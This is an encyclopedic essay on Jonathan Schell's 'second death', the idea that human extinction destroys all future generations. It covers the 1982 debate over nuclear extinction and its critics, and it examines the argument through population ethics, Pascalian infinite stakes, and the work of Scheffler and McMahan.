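# Jonathan Schell's "second death": human extinction as the loss of all future generations

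## The Fate of the Earth and the nuclear threat of 1982

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) used the term "second death" for the death of mankind as a species, as distinct from the deaths of all the people in it. He argued that a nuclear war that killed everyone would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later, and that this would be the greater loss. The same idea now appears throughout philosophical writing on human extinction from any cause, though it is less clear how much of that writing derives from his.

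Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. A catastrophe that kills nine people in ten but leaves the rest able to repopulate the earth is not extinction, and much of the dispute over Schell's book concerns this distinction. Future generations, whom Schell also calls the unborn, are all the people who would be born if humanity survived. Philosophers disagree about whether their never existing is a loss at all. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, so every additional good life adds to an outcome's value, and extinction would prevent an enormous number of such lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, which excludes people who never come into existence.

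Schell (1943–2014) was a staff writer at *The New Yorker* whose first two books attacked American strategy in Vietnam. According to van Munster and Sylvest's *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (2021), Schell first wrote about nuclear weapons in his third book, on the Nixon presidency, where he criticised deterrence, the theory that each side keeps the other from attacking by threatening to retaliate. *The New Yorker* ran the three essays of *The Fate of the Earth* in February 1982, and Knopf published them as a book in April. In the first, "A Republic of Insects and Grass", Schell describes what a full-scale nuclear war would do to people, societies and the natural world. In the second, "The Second Death", he asks what the extinction of the species would mean. In the third, "The Choice", he attacks deterrence and argues that nations must disarm and give up their sovereignty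 if mankind is to survive.

### How a nuclear war might end the species

Politicians of the time spoke of the end of nations, of civilisation, of mankind and of all life on earth more or less interchangeably. Schell thought these outcomes should be distinguished because they differed in likelihood and called for different responses. By his count, the world held some fifty thousand warheads with a combined yield of about twenty thousand megatons, a megaton being the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. He had little doubt that the blast, heat, fire and local fallout from such an arsenal would destroy the countries under attack as societies, and he dismissed talk of "recovery" as fantasy.

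Human extinction would require an effect that reached people far from the explosions. Schell thought the fighting might well spread beyond the Northern Hemisphere, but he did not rest his case on that. By his own figures, worldwide fallout would not cause extinction either. Using a 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences, he estimated that a ten-thousand-megaton war would expose each person in the Northern Hemisphere to four rems over two or three decades, enough to raise the death rate from cancer by about two per cent. He argued instead that nuclear war could cause extinction by damaging the ecosphere, meaning living things and the air, water and soil they depend on. He worried most about the ozone layer, whose loss he called "possibly the gravest global consequence" then known.

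A nuclear fireball is hot enough to make the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. If the bomb is larger than about a megaton, the fireball rises ten or fifteen kilometres and carries the resulting nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground. Schell feared that this light would blind insects, birds and beasts all over the world, scald crops, and kill off ocean species at the base of the food chain. He also listed changes in the climate, the slaughter on the targeted continents, and the likelihood that all these effects would interact "in unguessable ways".

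Schell concluded that a full-scale nuclear war "could lead to the extinction of mankind", but he acknowledged that this was uncertain. There might be no war. If there was one, the two sides might hold back some of their weapons, the damage to the ozone might be moderate, or the ecosphere might withstand even extreme damage. He granted that these were substantial reasons to think extinction unlikely even if a nuclear war came.

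Schell was alarmed partly because so much about the effects of nuclear weapons was unknown. They had repeatedly surprised the people who built them: the reach of the fallout from the 1954 Bikini test came as a shock, and nobody suspected the danger to the ozone until the 1970s. Nor could anyone find out by experiment whether a nuclear war would cause extinction, since there is only one earth. Schell also argued that extinction would end every human purpose, so the stake was "humanly speaking, infinite", and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He inferred that we must act as though we knew for certain that a nuclear war would end the species. The political scientist Joseph Nye called this "a verbal sleight-of-hand", as van Munster and Sylvest record. Nye was right to object, because a small chance of an enormous loss is a strong reason for caution but doesn't justify treating the loss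 as certain.

### What became of the claim

The most thorough early rebuttal came from inside the peace movement. In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Brian Martin (1982) estimated that a major global war would kill 400 to 450 million people directly, most of them in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Starvation and epidemics might kill several hundred million more. That would leave about four billion people alive, roughly nine-tenths of the world's population.

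Martin (1983) criticized Schell by name in *The fate of extinction arguments*, written the following spring. Schell's ozone figures were based on mid-1970s studies. Since then, Martin pointed out, both superpowers had been replacing their largest warheads with greater numbers of smaller ones, whose fireballs put little nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. He also doubted Schell's biological claims, because sunlight near the equator crosses roughly half the ozone that it does in the middle latitudes, yet nobody has found blindness to be more common there. Martin had read the same sources as Schell and found nothing in them to suggest that extinction was more than a remote possibility. He attributed the difference to Schell's habit of taking the worst interpretation each time and later dropping the qualifications.

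Others made similar complaints. Samuel Cohen, a career nuclear weapons physicist, objected in *Irresponsible Warnings*, his review for Reason, that Schell kept returning to twenty-megaton bombs, a size the Soviet Union had not tested for almost twenty years. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) noted that several of the experts Schell relied on had explicitly denied that a war might leave no survivors.

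The critics had the stronger case on ozone, at least for the arsenals that the superpowers were then building. But new research supported Schell's more general point that there would be further scientific surprises, as Martin conceded. In mid-1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could cut sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150 for several months. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published computer models of a "nuclear winter". They predicted that a war of as little as a hundred megatons could have far-reaching effects on the climate and, by van Munster and Sylvest's account, warned that nobody could exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Schell had considered smoke and dust, but the estimate he cited in 1982 was that they would cool the earth by about one degree Fahrenheit.

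Critics answered Sagan's group in *Nature* and *Foreign Affairs*. They generally accepted that a nuclear war would cause mass death and starvation but thought the effects would stop short of extinction. Later modelling has raised the estimated death toll, but not to the point of extinction. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, many times Martin's figure. Martin had expected hunger to stay mostly within the bombed regions. Schell seems to have chosen the wrong mechanism, and Martin seems to have underestimated the toll. The weak step in the argument for extinction is still the one from billions of deaths to the death of everyone.

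Schell welcomed the nuclear winter studies and discussed them over several pages of his next book, *The Abolition* (1984), but he did not make his case depend on them. The exact odds of extinction mattered less to him than the fact that it had become possible.

### The freeze movement and the quarrel over sovereignty

The technical objections did little to reduce the book's popularity. In March 1982, a month before it went on sale, Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* already called it one of the most talked-about books of the year, although the article got its title wrong. For a while, only Jane Fonda's workout book outsold it.

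*The Fate of the Earth* appeared as Americans were organising for a nuclear freeze, a mutual and verifiable halt by the United States and the Soviet Union to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Surveys showed Americans in favour of a freeze by about three to one. In *Freeze*, written for *The Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Peter deLeon (1982) of the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, reviewed five of the books that fed the campaign. He thought Schell's was probably the most flawed of them and also the most important, because it made readers face moral questions that nuclear strategists had long neglected. Wrong, who was much less friendly, observed in *Partisan Review* that the book had become "almost instantly a scriptural text" and that protest groups were naming themselves after it. The Reagan White House organised a response. In *The End of the Future*,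 a review for the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan gave Reagan's belligerence most of the credit for rousing the public, and Schell's articles a considerable share of the rest. He was less convinced by what Schell said about the unborn. Not everyone in Washington took the book seriously, and Sagan (1983) listed it among popular works on extinction that people had "labeled disreputable".

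Schell wanted much more than a freeze, and he explains why at the start of the second essay. If a world council ordered the destruction of every nuclear weapon, governments could rebuild them, perhaps in months. If the council also destroyed the weapons factories, and the factories that make those factories, it would gain a few decades at most. Even if it burned the blueprints, engineers would draw them again. The danger comes from knowledge of physics, which mankind cannot unlearn, so technical measures can only lengthen the time needed to rearm. A lasting solution therefore had to be political and worldwide. In the third essay he called for total disarmament, including conventional weapons, and for some peaceful way to make the decisions that sovereign states had always made by war.

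Many reviewers found this the weakest part of the book. The historian Theodore Draper, writing in The New York Review of Books in July 1982, called it "a disguised counsel of despair" because if safety required us to reinvent the world, the chances of saving the human race must be close to nothing. Draper also disputed Schell's argument that the threat of retaliation was hollow because the leaders of a country annihilated by a first strike would have no rational purpose in striking back. He replied that no attacker could count on so perfect a strike. He added that if, as Schell claimed, a large attack would also ruin the attacker's country by damaging the ozone layer, then striking first is as suicidal as striking second. A government that sees this has every reason to hold back, as defenders of deterrence had been arguing.

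Wrong pointed out a related shift in Schell's argument. In the first two essays, Schell describes a devastated America as the worst that could happen, with little concern for how the war began. In the third, he needs the devastation to result from a Soviet first strike, and a possible catastrophe starts to look probable. Wrong also wrote in Partisan Review that Schell gave too little weight to his own admission that fear of nuclear war had already stopped the superpowers from fighting each other. He took Schell to be proposing a world government, which is a natural reading, though Schell left the design of the new order to others.

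Unlike these reviewers, Martin accepted that national sovereignty lay near the root of the danger. But he could not find a strategy in Schell's argument. Schell seemed to hope that knowledge and public opinion would persuade national leaders, whose power rests on the institutions he wanted to replace.

By 1984 Schell had softened his position. A review of *The Abolition* in The New York Review of Books quotes him as seeking a way to get rid of nuclear weapons without a world government, "which the world shows virtually no interest in founding". In 1982, disarmament had looked insufficient because countries would still know how to rebuild their weapons. His new proposal relied on that same knowledge to sustain disarmament. Every country would know that a disarmed country could rebuild its weapons, so deterrence could continue with no weapons in place.

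### Earlier writers on the end of the species

The idea that the end of humanity would be a special kind of disaster is older than nuclear weapons. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) that a universal refusal to have children would be, from a utilitarian standpoint, the greatest crime conceivable. Because nobody in Sidgwick's case has to die early, it is a closer precursor to Schell's argument than most warnings about war. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories warned of extinction by nuclear war in a public manifesto, asking whether mankind would renounce war or put an end to itself.

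The German philosopher Günther Anders came even closer to Schell's idea, writing in 1956 that the sentence "all men are mortal" had given way to a new one, that mankind as a whole can be killed. A German magazine accused Schell of plagiarism because of the similarity, and Anders backed the charge, but a court cleared Schell. Van Munster and Sylvest find that the two men's vocabulary and methods clearly overlap, but that Anders often exaggerated to shock, while Schell tried to extrapolate from the best evidence he could get. The phrase "second death" already appears in the Book of Revelation, where it means the final punishment of the damned. Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international relations, had also argued in 1961 that nuclear death changed the meaning of human existence, and that people were mistaken to treat it as a larger amount of an old kind of destruction.

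Morgenthau and Schell both drew on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, and van Munster and Sylvest find much of Schell's lasting value in what he took from her. They wrote their reappraisal for scholars of international relations, most of whom had ignored him. They value his ecological thinking because he was among the first to bring earth system science to a wide readership, and he came to see nuclear war and global warming as related threats. They also draw attention to his idea of extinction, which was not part of the dispute over ozone and smoke. Sagan's group and its critics thought of extinction as the most extreme form of mass death, but Schell thought of it as the end of birth, drawing on Arendt's notion of natality, the capacity for new beginnings that each new person brings into the world.

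## The death of everyone alive and the loss of everyone to come

Schell called the cancellation of all future generations a separate loss from the deaths of everyone alive, and "in a sense even huger". He expected most readers to miss it, because the thought of billions of deaths leaves little attention for anything else. He therefore described two imaginary catastrophes in the essay "The Second Death" to distinguish the two losses.

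### Two catastrophes

In one case, a nuclear war kills most people, but a few million survive on an earth that happens to remain habitable. The species goes on and may one day return to its former numbers. In the other, the sterilisation case, a substance in the environment makes everyone infertile but does no other harm. People live out their natural lives, no children are born to replace them, and eventually no people are left.

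| | Early deaths | Loss of all future generations |
|---|---|---|
| War with a few million survivors | Billions | No |
| Sterilisation case | None | Yes |
| War that ends the species | Everyone alive | Yes |

Since each loss can occur without the other, the loss of future generations can't be just a redescription of the deaths. The table separates the two a little too cleanly, though. A war with survivors also prevents the births of the children and grandchildren the dead would have had. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, pointed out that a large nuclear war would greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives even if it didn't cause extinction. In the sterilisation case, people would presumably suffer from being childless and from growing old with no young people around them. Schell stipulates that the sterilisation leaves them otherwise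 unharmed.

The cases also don't show which loss is greater. Schell never asks which catastrophe would be worse, and readers could reasonably disagree. Someone forced to choose might prefer sterilisation because it spares billions of people from burning or starving. Comparing the losses would require adding one to the other and seeing how much worse things get, as Parfit later did with three outcomes. Schell hedges his own ranking with "in a sense". His stronger phrase, "categorically different from, and immeasurably greater than", comes from the end of the first essay, where he compares the risk of extinction with other risks. So the ranking needs support from elsewhere in the book.

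### Why "second" death

Schell explains the name "second death" through Genesis. Adam and Eve ate from the tree of knowledge, and God took away their immortality, so every person must die. By learning how to release nuclear energy, mankind has eaten more of the same fruit and now faces a second death, its own. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, misremembers the phrase as "double death" and connects it with nuclear winter, a theory that came after Schell's book. "Double" suggests more people dying, but Schell meant that mankind itself can die.

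Schell knew that this second death might seem redundant to a reader who will die anyway and can lose everything only once. He replies that extinction threatens what people hold in common. "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," he writes. Everyone now living has already been born, so worrying about the loss of birth can't be selfish.

Schell drew on Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) for his account of what people hold in common. She contrasts the private realm of feelings, thoughts and sensations, which ends with each person's death, with the common world of institutions, cities, art and science, which we enter at birth and leave behind when we die. Animal species also outlast their members, but their generations, which Schell compares to waves on a beach, know nothing of one another. Human beings have language and records, so they can learn from the dead and start work that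 only the unborn will finish.

Schell also cites Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. The French Revolution horrified Burke because he thought one generation was squandering what many had built. But as Schell observes, the heirs themselves were never in danger. Nuclear weapons could destroy the inheritance and also prevent the heirs from being born.

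This helps to explain why the sterilisation case is a catastrophe even though it leaves every library standing. It also reveals a possibility that the two cases leave out, which is that a few million survivors, struggling to live off ruined land, might keep the species going but lose most of their common world. Schell tends to treat the survival of the species and the survival of the common world as the same thing.

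In his review, Wrong joked that Schell's obsession with the unborn made him think of Noah's Ark. He asked why a few selected people could not be sent to Tristan da Cunha, or into deep caverns, with the records of civilisation and no textbooks on modern physics. He conceded that this was irrelevant from Schell's standpoint, but it is a fair test of Schell's view. If losing all future generations is much worse than the death of everyone alive, a refuge that prevents only the first loss should be worth a great deal. Schell considers a similar idea, escape by spaceship, but objects that the passengers would take with them the knowledge of how to build the weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that a refuge could make mankind safe for ever, but it might still get the species through the next war.

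The common world also helps explain why extinction seems worse than failing to settle a second planet. In McMahan's comparison, settling one would roughly double the number of future people, so failing to do so would deny life to about as many people as extinction would. Hardly anyone thinks that failure would be as bad as extinction, so the number of missing lives can't be the whole explanation. McMahan's solution is that extinction would also end the evolution of our culture and rob the lives of existing people of much of their meaning.

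He had criticised Schell in the *London Review of Books* for being unable to solve this problem. In the 1986 chapter he called that criticism unjust, since the ideas behind his own solution were already implicit in Schell's book. But he also wrote that Schell's crucial assumptions are controversial and undefended, so Schell has explained why future generations might matter without justifying the claim that they do. That seems right about the common world, because Schell's pages on Arendt and Burke give no argument to someone who doubts that a culture has value apart from the people who enjoy it.

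### The source of all worth

People want the species to survive, but they also want to be free, prosperous and justly treated. Schell's deeper reason for setting extinction apart starts from the practical question of how much survival should count against those other goals.

We normally settle such conflicts with standards, but Schell argues that every standard we have assumes that human beings exist. A useful thing is useful to somebody, justice requires a society, and beauty requires a mind that can perceive it. We therefore cannot use these standards to measure mankind as a whole. Nor can we compare mankind with others of its kind, since we know of none. If we imagine a god or an alien looking down on the empty earth and regretting our absence, we have added a survivor to feel the loss.

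Schell concludes that mankind is the source of worth rather than one valuable thing among many. Paintings might outlast us, but nobody would be left to find them beautiful. He also uses "second death" here to mean the loss of the source of all subjects of experience, whereas a person's death ends one such subject. From this he infers that we must never place anything within human life above the life of mankind.

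The inference fails because if no standard can measure mankind, no standard can show that mankind is worth more than liberty. For the same reason, the argument about worth can't show that the loss of future generations is the larger of the two losses. Schell partly recognizes this when he declines to call our disappearance simply a bad thing, on the grounds that mankind is the source of evil as well as good. He also overstates the claim that worth depends on us. He mentions that animals share many of our needs and desires, and many animals would still be alive after the sterilisation case, feeling pleasure and pain with no human being to observe it.

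Two of Schell's other arguments are stronger because neither requires measuring mankind's worth. The simpler one is that liberty exists only within human life, so anyone who destroyed the species for the sake of liberty would destroy liberty too. He compares this to burning down a house to redecorate the living room. The argument is decisive against choosing extinction to save some part of human life, but much less so against running a small risk of extinction, because if the gamble succeeds, both humanity and liberty survive.

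Schell's other argument is about humility. He writes that only people who thought they had the final truth could conclude that they had good reason to end human life. Everyone else should leave the question open for later generations, who may know better. Uncertainty about the worth of mankind then becomes a reason to keep it going, since a mistaken decision to continue can be corrected later, unlike a mistaken decision to stop. A convinced pessimist could reply that the suffering in the meantime can't be undone either. Still, the argument gives Schell a reason to favour survival, which the argument from unmeasurable worth did not.

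### A fraction of infinity

Schell meant the claim that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity" to show that even a small risk of extinction is intolerable, but taken literally, it defeats his purpose.

The expected loss from a risk is the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. If the loss from extinction is infinite, a 2 per cent risk of extinction has an expected loss of 0.02 × ∞, which is infinite. A 0.01 per cent risk has an expected loss of 0.0001 × ∞, which is also infinite. So a policy that makes extinction two hundred times less likely is no better, by this measure, than the policy it replaces.

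Disarmament would not eliminate the risk either, because governments could always rearm. Schell imagines a companion to the doomsday clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that would show how long people can be sure of being safe from nuclear destruction. In 1982 its hands would stand at midnight or a fraction of a second before. Disarmament backed by lasting political arrangements might eventually move them back by decades or centuries, but no generation could ever put the clock away. Some risk therefore remains under every policy. Any positive risk multiplied by infinity is infinite, so by this arithmetic the world Schell wanted is exactly as bad as the one he was trying to escape.

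Philosophers know the problem from Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should try to believe in God because any chance of infinite bliss outweighs every finite loss. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2017 workshop paper on climate policy by Matthew Rendall, applies the problem to human extinction. If extinction were literally an infinite loss, cutting emissions and burning as much fuel as possible would have the same infinite expected loss, because either could conceivably lead to catastrophe. Cuts might cause a depression, which might bring militarist governments to power and lead to nuclear war. Rendall answers that the loss would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter.

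If the loss from extinction, L, is finite, the value of different reductions in risk can be compared. Cutting the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent is worth 0.01L, and cutting it from 2 per cent to 0.01 per cent is worth almost twice as much. If L were equivalent to only ten billion lives, the first reduction would be worth a hundred million lives. Schell could have argued for urgency on this basis, but he would then have had to accept that a small enough risk might be worth running for a large enough benefit, which he wanted to rule out.

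A defender of Schell may be able to keep the infinite stake. In a defence of Pascal's Wager, Jackson and Rogers argue that objections of this type expose a formal problem but leave the substance of the reasoning intact. Schell's defender could similarly compare policies first by how likely they make extinction, and consider everything else only to break ties. Under this rule, a 0.01 per cent risk is better than a 2 per cent one. But we would also have to give up any amount of freedom or happiness for the slightest reduction in the risk. The rule also makes probability the most important fact about a policy, whereas Schell had claimed that the possibility and the certainty of extinction are morally the same.

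It may be fairer to take him at his word that infinity was an "analogy". In his next sentence, he argues without the analogy that we have no right to gamble, because if we lose, nobody will ever get another chance. This is a good argument from irreversibility. It justifies far more caution than we show towards disasters from which people can recover, but it doesn't establish how much.

Nye thinks we owe future generations roughly equal access to values such as life and liberty. This requires a high chance of survival, but "does not require the absence of all risk". He also disputes that nuclear war must come sooner or later. He compares human decisions to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next, while people who think war is inevitable often imagine a series of independent coin tosses. War was less likely in 1963, for example, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened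 the leaders in 1962. According to the Kirkus review of his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics*, Nye accused Schell of the gambler's fallacy. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of inevitable war, but it doesn't address the argument from infinity, which needs only a single risk.

Small risks add up if they persist. Nye remarked that Russian roulette with a hundred chambers is very different from Russian roulette with six. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, replies that this is true if one plays only a few times. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war passes 50 per cent after sixty-nine years. The disagreement depends on whether the annual risk keeps falling, and eight decades without a nuclear war between great powers are too few to tell. Rendall would have Russia and the United States cut their arsenals to about two hundred warheads each.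 He doesn't argue that the nuclear powers should disarm completely, because a failed attempt could make catastrophic war more likely.

How bad extinction would be can still change which policy is best. In 1980, two years before Schell's book, the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for choosing between potential disasters when people can rank the outcomes and their probabilities but can't put reliable figures on them. The rule was that they should minimise the chance that any disaster happens. He thought this favoured nuclear deterrence over unilateral disarmament. McMahan replied that the rule favours deterrence only on assumptions about the probabilities that are far from obviously true. In his own argument, he also took into account how bad each disaster would be. He argued that the more important it is to prevent nuclear war, the greater the risk of Soviet domination we should accept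 to prevent it.

Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction and no chance of Soviet domination, while disarmament carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of domination. Kavka's rule favours deterrence, because its chance of disaster is 2 per cent rather than 11. If we weigh the losses, disarmament is better whenever extinction is more than ten times as bad as Soviet domination. Someone who counts only the people now alive might doubt that extinction is that much worse, but someone who counts everyone who could ever live probably would not. The loss of future generations, if it is a loss at all, can therefore decide the matter even if it is finite. The two sides disagreed, however, about the real probabilities. Martin granted that the threat of extinction would warrant extraordinary efforts, but noted that this doesn't settle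 which efforts to make.

### Jaspers and the limits of survival

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers was one of the few people to say outright that mankind might be right to risk its own destruction. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958) he argued that a free life is worth more than mere life, and that people may therefore stake "individual life as well as all life" on it. Schell took him seriously because the idea goes back to Socrates, who taught that the moral life is a higher good than survival and died for it.

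Schell answers that Jaspers applies a principle for individuals to the species. Socrates claimed absolute authority for his conscience over his own conduct, but not over other people, and he stayed in Athens to die because he put his city's good above his own interests. Mankind can't give up its life for others, as a person can, because it already includes all the others. What Jaspers presented as self-sacrifice was in practice aggression "by a few against all", since one or two governments were claiming a right to endanger every country for the sake of their own beliefs. Even unanimous consent among the living would not be enough for Schell, because nobody can consult the unborn.

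McMahan makes a similar point about risk. Each citizen may be willing to risk death for his country, but perhaps only on the assumption that others will survive him. So it doesn't follow that citizens are willing to risk everyone's death.

The charge of aggression is the best part of Schell's reply, and it doesn't depend on any view about people who never exist. But disarmament would also impose a risk, that of conquest, on people who had not agreed to it. The objection must therefore be that the risk of extinction is too terrible to impose, and whether that is true depends on how bad extinction is. Schell also appeals to the unborn, but it is unclear how an act can wrong people it prevents from existing.

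Schell argued that nothing can justify extinction, but he also warned against treating human survival as an end that justifies any means short of extinction. Most governments already excuse abuses in the name of national security, and he feared what they would do in the name of the species. He saw a glimpse of this in the détente of the 1970s, when Soviet authorities began to call their critics "wreckers of détente". President Nixon invited Americans to accept his violations of the Constitution as a minor sacrifice for his "structure of peace", and Soviet leaders defended him over Watergate. Schell thought repression was by far the lesser evil, because every political system eventually changes and extinction is permanent, but he still refused to permit crimes in order to prevent extinction. Nor did he think the duty of the species to survive gave any individual a right to survive at other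 people's expense, and he remarked that the world was in no danger from a shortage of people.

This refusal can't come from the size of the stake, because if extinction is infinitely bad, or even just vastly worse than anything else, a crime that made it slightly less likely would be easy to justify. Schell takes his limit from Socrates and Christ, who taught that people should answer even the worst evil with good. So he holds both that no goal is worth the risk of extinction and that some acts are wrong whatever they might prevent. These principles are compatible, but only if the second is a limit on what we may do rather than another quantity to weigh against L.

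The limit doesn't answer a worry that several of Schell's critics shared. Wrong asked whether Schell had made survival so absolute that it became acceptable to surrender to the Russians, or at least to press every government that might listen to give up its nuclear weapons at once, although Schell denied intending this. Several people Wrong knew said the book had brought them to this conclusion, though he suspected they had long leaned that way. Nye warned, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, that if we give one value absolute priority "we are likely to get that value and little else". A ban on crimes would stop a government from jailing dissidents to keep the peace, but not from surrendering. If surrender were the only way to avoid a serious risk of extinction, Schell's premises would seem to require it.

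## Who loses if nobody is left

A loss normally falls on somebody. When a city burns down, its people lose their homes, and when a man dies, his family loses him. Schell could find nobody in this position once the species had ended, and he turned the difficulty into an argument against his own view. In outline:

1. Nothing is a loss unless somebody loses by it.
2. After extinction, the people who were alive are dead, so they can't miss the generations that would have followed.
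3. The unborn never exist, so they can't miss their lives.
4. No other person is left.
5. Therefore the cancellation of future generations is no loss.

Schell asks who would miss human life if we extinguished it. He replies that the only honest answer is "Nobody", and grants that "there cannot be loss when there is no loser".

Schell quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who held that death is nothing to fear because nobody remains to suffer it. This argument doesn't show that early deaths are harmless, and most people think that a woman killed at thirty has lost the rest of her life. The puzzle of who suffers the loss is much harder to resolve for the unborn, because they never exist.

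Schell thought this explained why people found extinction so hard to care about. If we imagine our descendants running out of oil or food, we can picture their plight and sympathise, but extinction leaves no one to sympathise with. He noticed something similar when imagining nuclear attacks. An attack of tens or hundreds of megatons would leave countless kinds of suffering to describe, but at thousands of megatons there would be fewer and fewer sufferers and less and less to say. After extinction, no one would remain to mourn the dead or punish the killers. He considered genocide the closest precedent, but survivors of the Nazi camps testified, and there was an outside world that could remember what they said.

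An obvious solution is to deny the opening premise. On the total view, for example, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Schell never considers this solution. Instead, he looks for people our choice affects, and finds them among those alive now and those who will be born if we survive.

### The shadow over the living

Nobody experiences being dead, but knowing that we will die affects how we live, and Schell thought the prospect of extinction did the same. On this account, the living are already losing something. He describes marriage as a public promise that looks forward to children. Politicians promise a better world to grandchildren who may never be born. Artists work for future audiences, but in the nuclear age even a masterpiece may be forgotten because nobody is left to remember it. He suspected that the "happenings" of then-recent art, which left no lasting work,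 were an unconscious adjustment to a world where posterity was no longer certain.

Schell had little evidence for this, and admitted that "no one can prove that it alters the way we live". By his own account, most people had ignored the danger for thirty-six years. He took that as a symptom too, arguing that a society that deadens itself to its own destruction will be slow to respond to lesser evils. If both anxiety and indifference confirm the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. American birth rates may not be good evidence, but they reached their post-war peak in the 1950s, soon after the hydrogen bomb was developed.

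The idea is more convincing if extinction is certain. In the sterilisation case, Schell imagines the last people watching marriage, politics, art and learning become futile, and wonders whether they would want to go on living. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler examined such a world at much greater length in his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

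Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He thinks few of us would be indifferent. Cancer researchers might stop work, since a cure may be decades away and would then help people only briefly, and couples would be less keen to have children. To check that this is more than fear for our loved ones, he turns to the infertile world, where nobody has to die early. He conjectures that people there would lose confidence in the value of many activities, perhaps even reading a novel or eating a good meal. Yet people carry on cheerfully now, although everyone alive today will die before very long. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

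He takes the infertile world from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992) and notes a blog post and a newspaper column from 2009 on a similar theme. The lecture that introduces the case does not mention Schell, who described it ten years before James.

Scheffler is more careful than Schell to note exceptions. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever in an infertile world, and friendship might matter more. He also considers a selfish explanation for the despair, that the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. But even if robots could look after them, he does not believe people would face the end calmly.

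Even so, the despair can't be what makes extinction bad. Mark Johnston, reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, describes this demoralisation as a response to "another catastrophe taking place after your death". That seems right, and it means people must think of extinction as a catastrophe before the thought of it can demoralise them. Scheffler likewise says of his asteroid that we would have nothing to be distressed about if the event itself didn't matter to us.

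The harm to the living also depends on what they believe. Suppose something kills everyone painlessly in their sleep one night, without warning. Because nobody saw it coming, no marriages suffered and no painter gave up, so on this account the only harm is the early deaths. If everyone wrongly believed the world was about to end, they would despair just as much as if it were true, though no future generations would be lost. Schell's observations about love and art may be a good reason not to live under a nuclear threat, but they don't show that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. He even remarks that nuclear war, by killing quickly, "would spare us those barren, bitter decades" of the sterilisation case.

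McMahan, who makes a similar argument about the living in his 1986 essay, leaves open whether being the last generation would make things worse for them even if they didn't know it. Scheffler offers a reason to think it would. If a drug made the inhabitants of the infertile world falsely believe that humanity had a future, they would feel better. But he thinks that before taking it, they would expect their activities to remain just as pointless, because the value of those activities depends on the future itself, not on belief in it. If they are right, a cancer researcher who dies on the night of the unforeseen extinction has lost something without noticing, because her work was worth less than she thought.

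Scheffler finds this plausible for medical research and is less sure about scholarship. In any case, the loss is too small to support Schell's ranking. Scheffler observes that the eventual end of the universe hardly troubles us, and we seem to need humanity to last only for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths. If so, an extinction ten thousand years from now would take little or nothing from anyone alive today, though it would still prevent all later generations from being born.

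Schell denied that the damage to the living was the main reason to prevent extinction. If we wanted future people only as an audience for our art or as successors to finish our work, we would be using them, like a philanthropist who values the poor for the chance to look generous. In the London Review of Books, McMahan made the simpler objection that other things could damage our lives just as badly, and we would not think them as terrible as extinction.

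### Born for their own sakes

Schell thought life an unusual gift because people can be glad to receive it but can't mourn it if they are never born. Extinction therefore has no victims among the unborn, though survival benefits the people who are born as a result. He says we should want above all "that people be born, for their own sakes". In the nuclear age, people have to bring about humanity's survival and can no longer take it for granted.

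Someone who holds a person-affecting view can reply that extinction isn't worse for the future people it prevents from existing. Suppose that Anna will be born in 2150 if we avoid a war, and will enjoy her life. If survival is better for her than extinction, then extinction must be worse for her than survival. But if extinction happens, there is no Anna for it to be worse for, so survival isn't better for her either. The philosopher Jan Narveson was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. He saw nothing wrong with the species dying out if everybody freely chose to have no children.

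McMahan's essay supplies the argument that Schell's thought lacked. He begins with a child whose life would be so miserable that it would be worse than no life. Nearly everyone agrees that creating such a child would be wrong, other things being equal, and the most natural explanation is that it would be bad for the child. But if coming into existence can be bad for someone whose life is wretched, it can also be good for someone whose life is worth living. We have some moral reason to benefit people, so we have some reason to create happy people. This avoids the difficulty about Anna, because her life can be good for her even if never existing would not have been worse for her.

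A defender of Narveson can answer that the wretched child has a complaint, while the happy child who never exists has none. McMahan calls the underlying principle the Complainant Requirement, which says that an act can't be wrong unless there is or would be someone for whom it is bad, or worse. He rejects it using a case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A society adopts a policy that gives small benefits to people now alive and leaves later generations much worse off than they might have been, though their lives are still worth living. The policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so eventually nobody alive would have existed without it. Since the policy is worse for nobody, the Complainant Requirement permits it, yet it seems clearly wrong.

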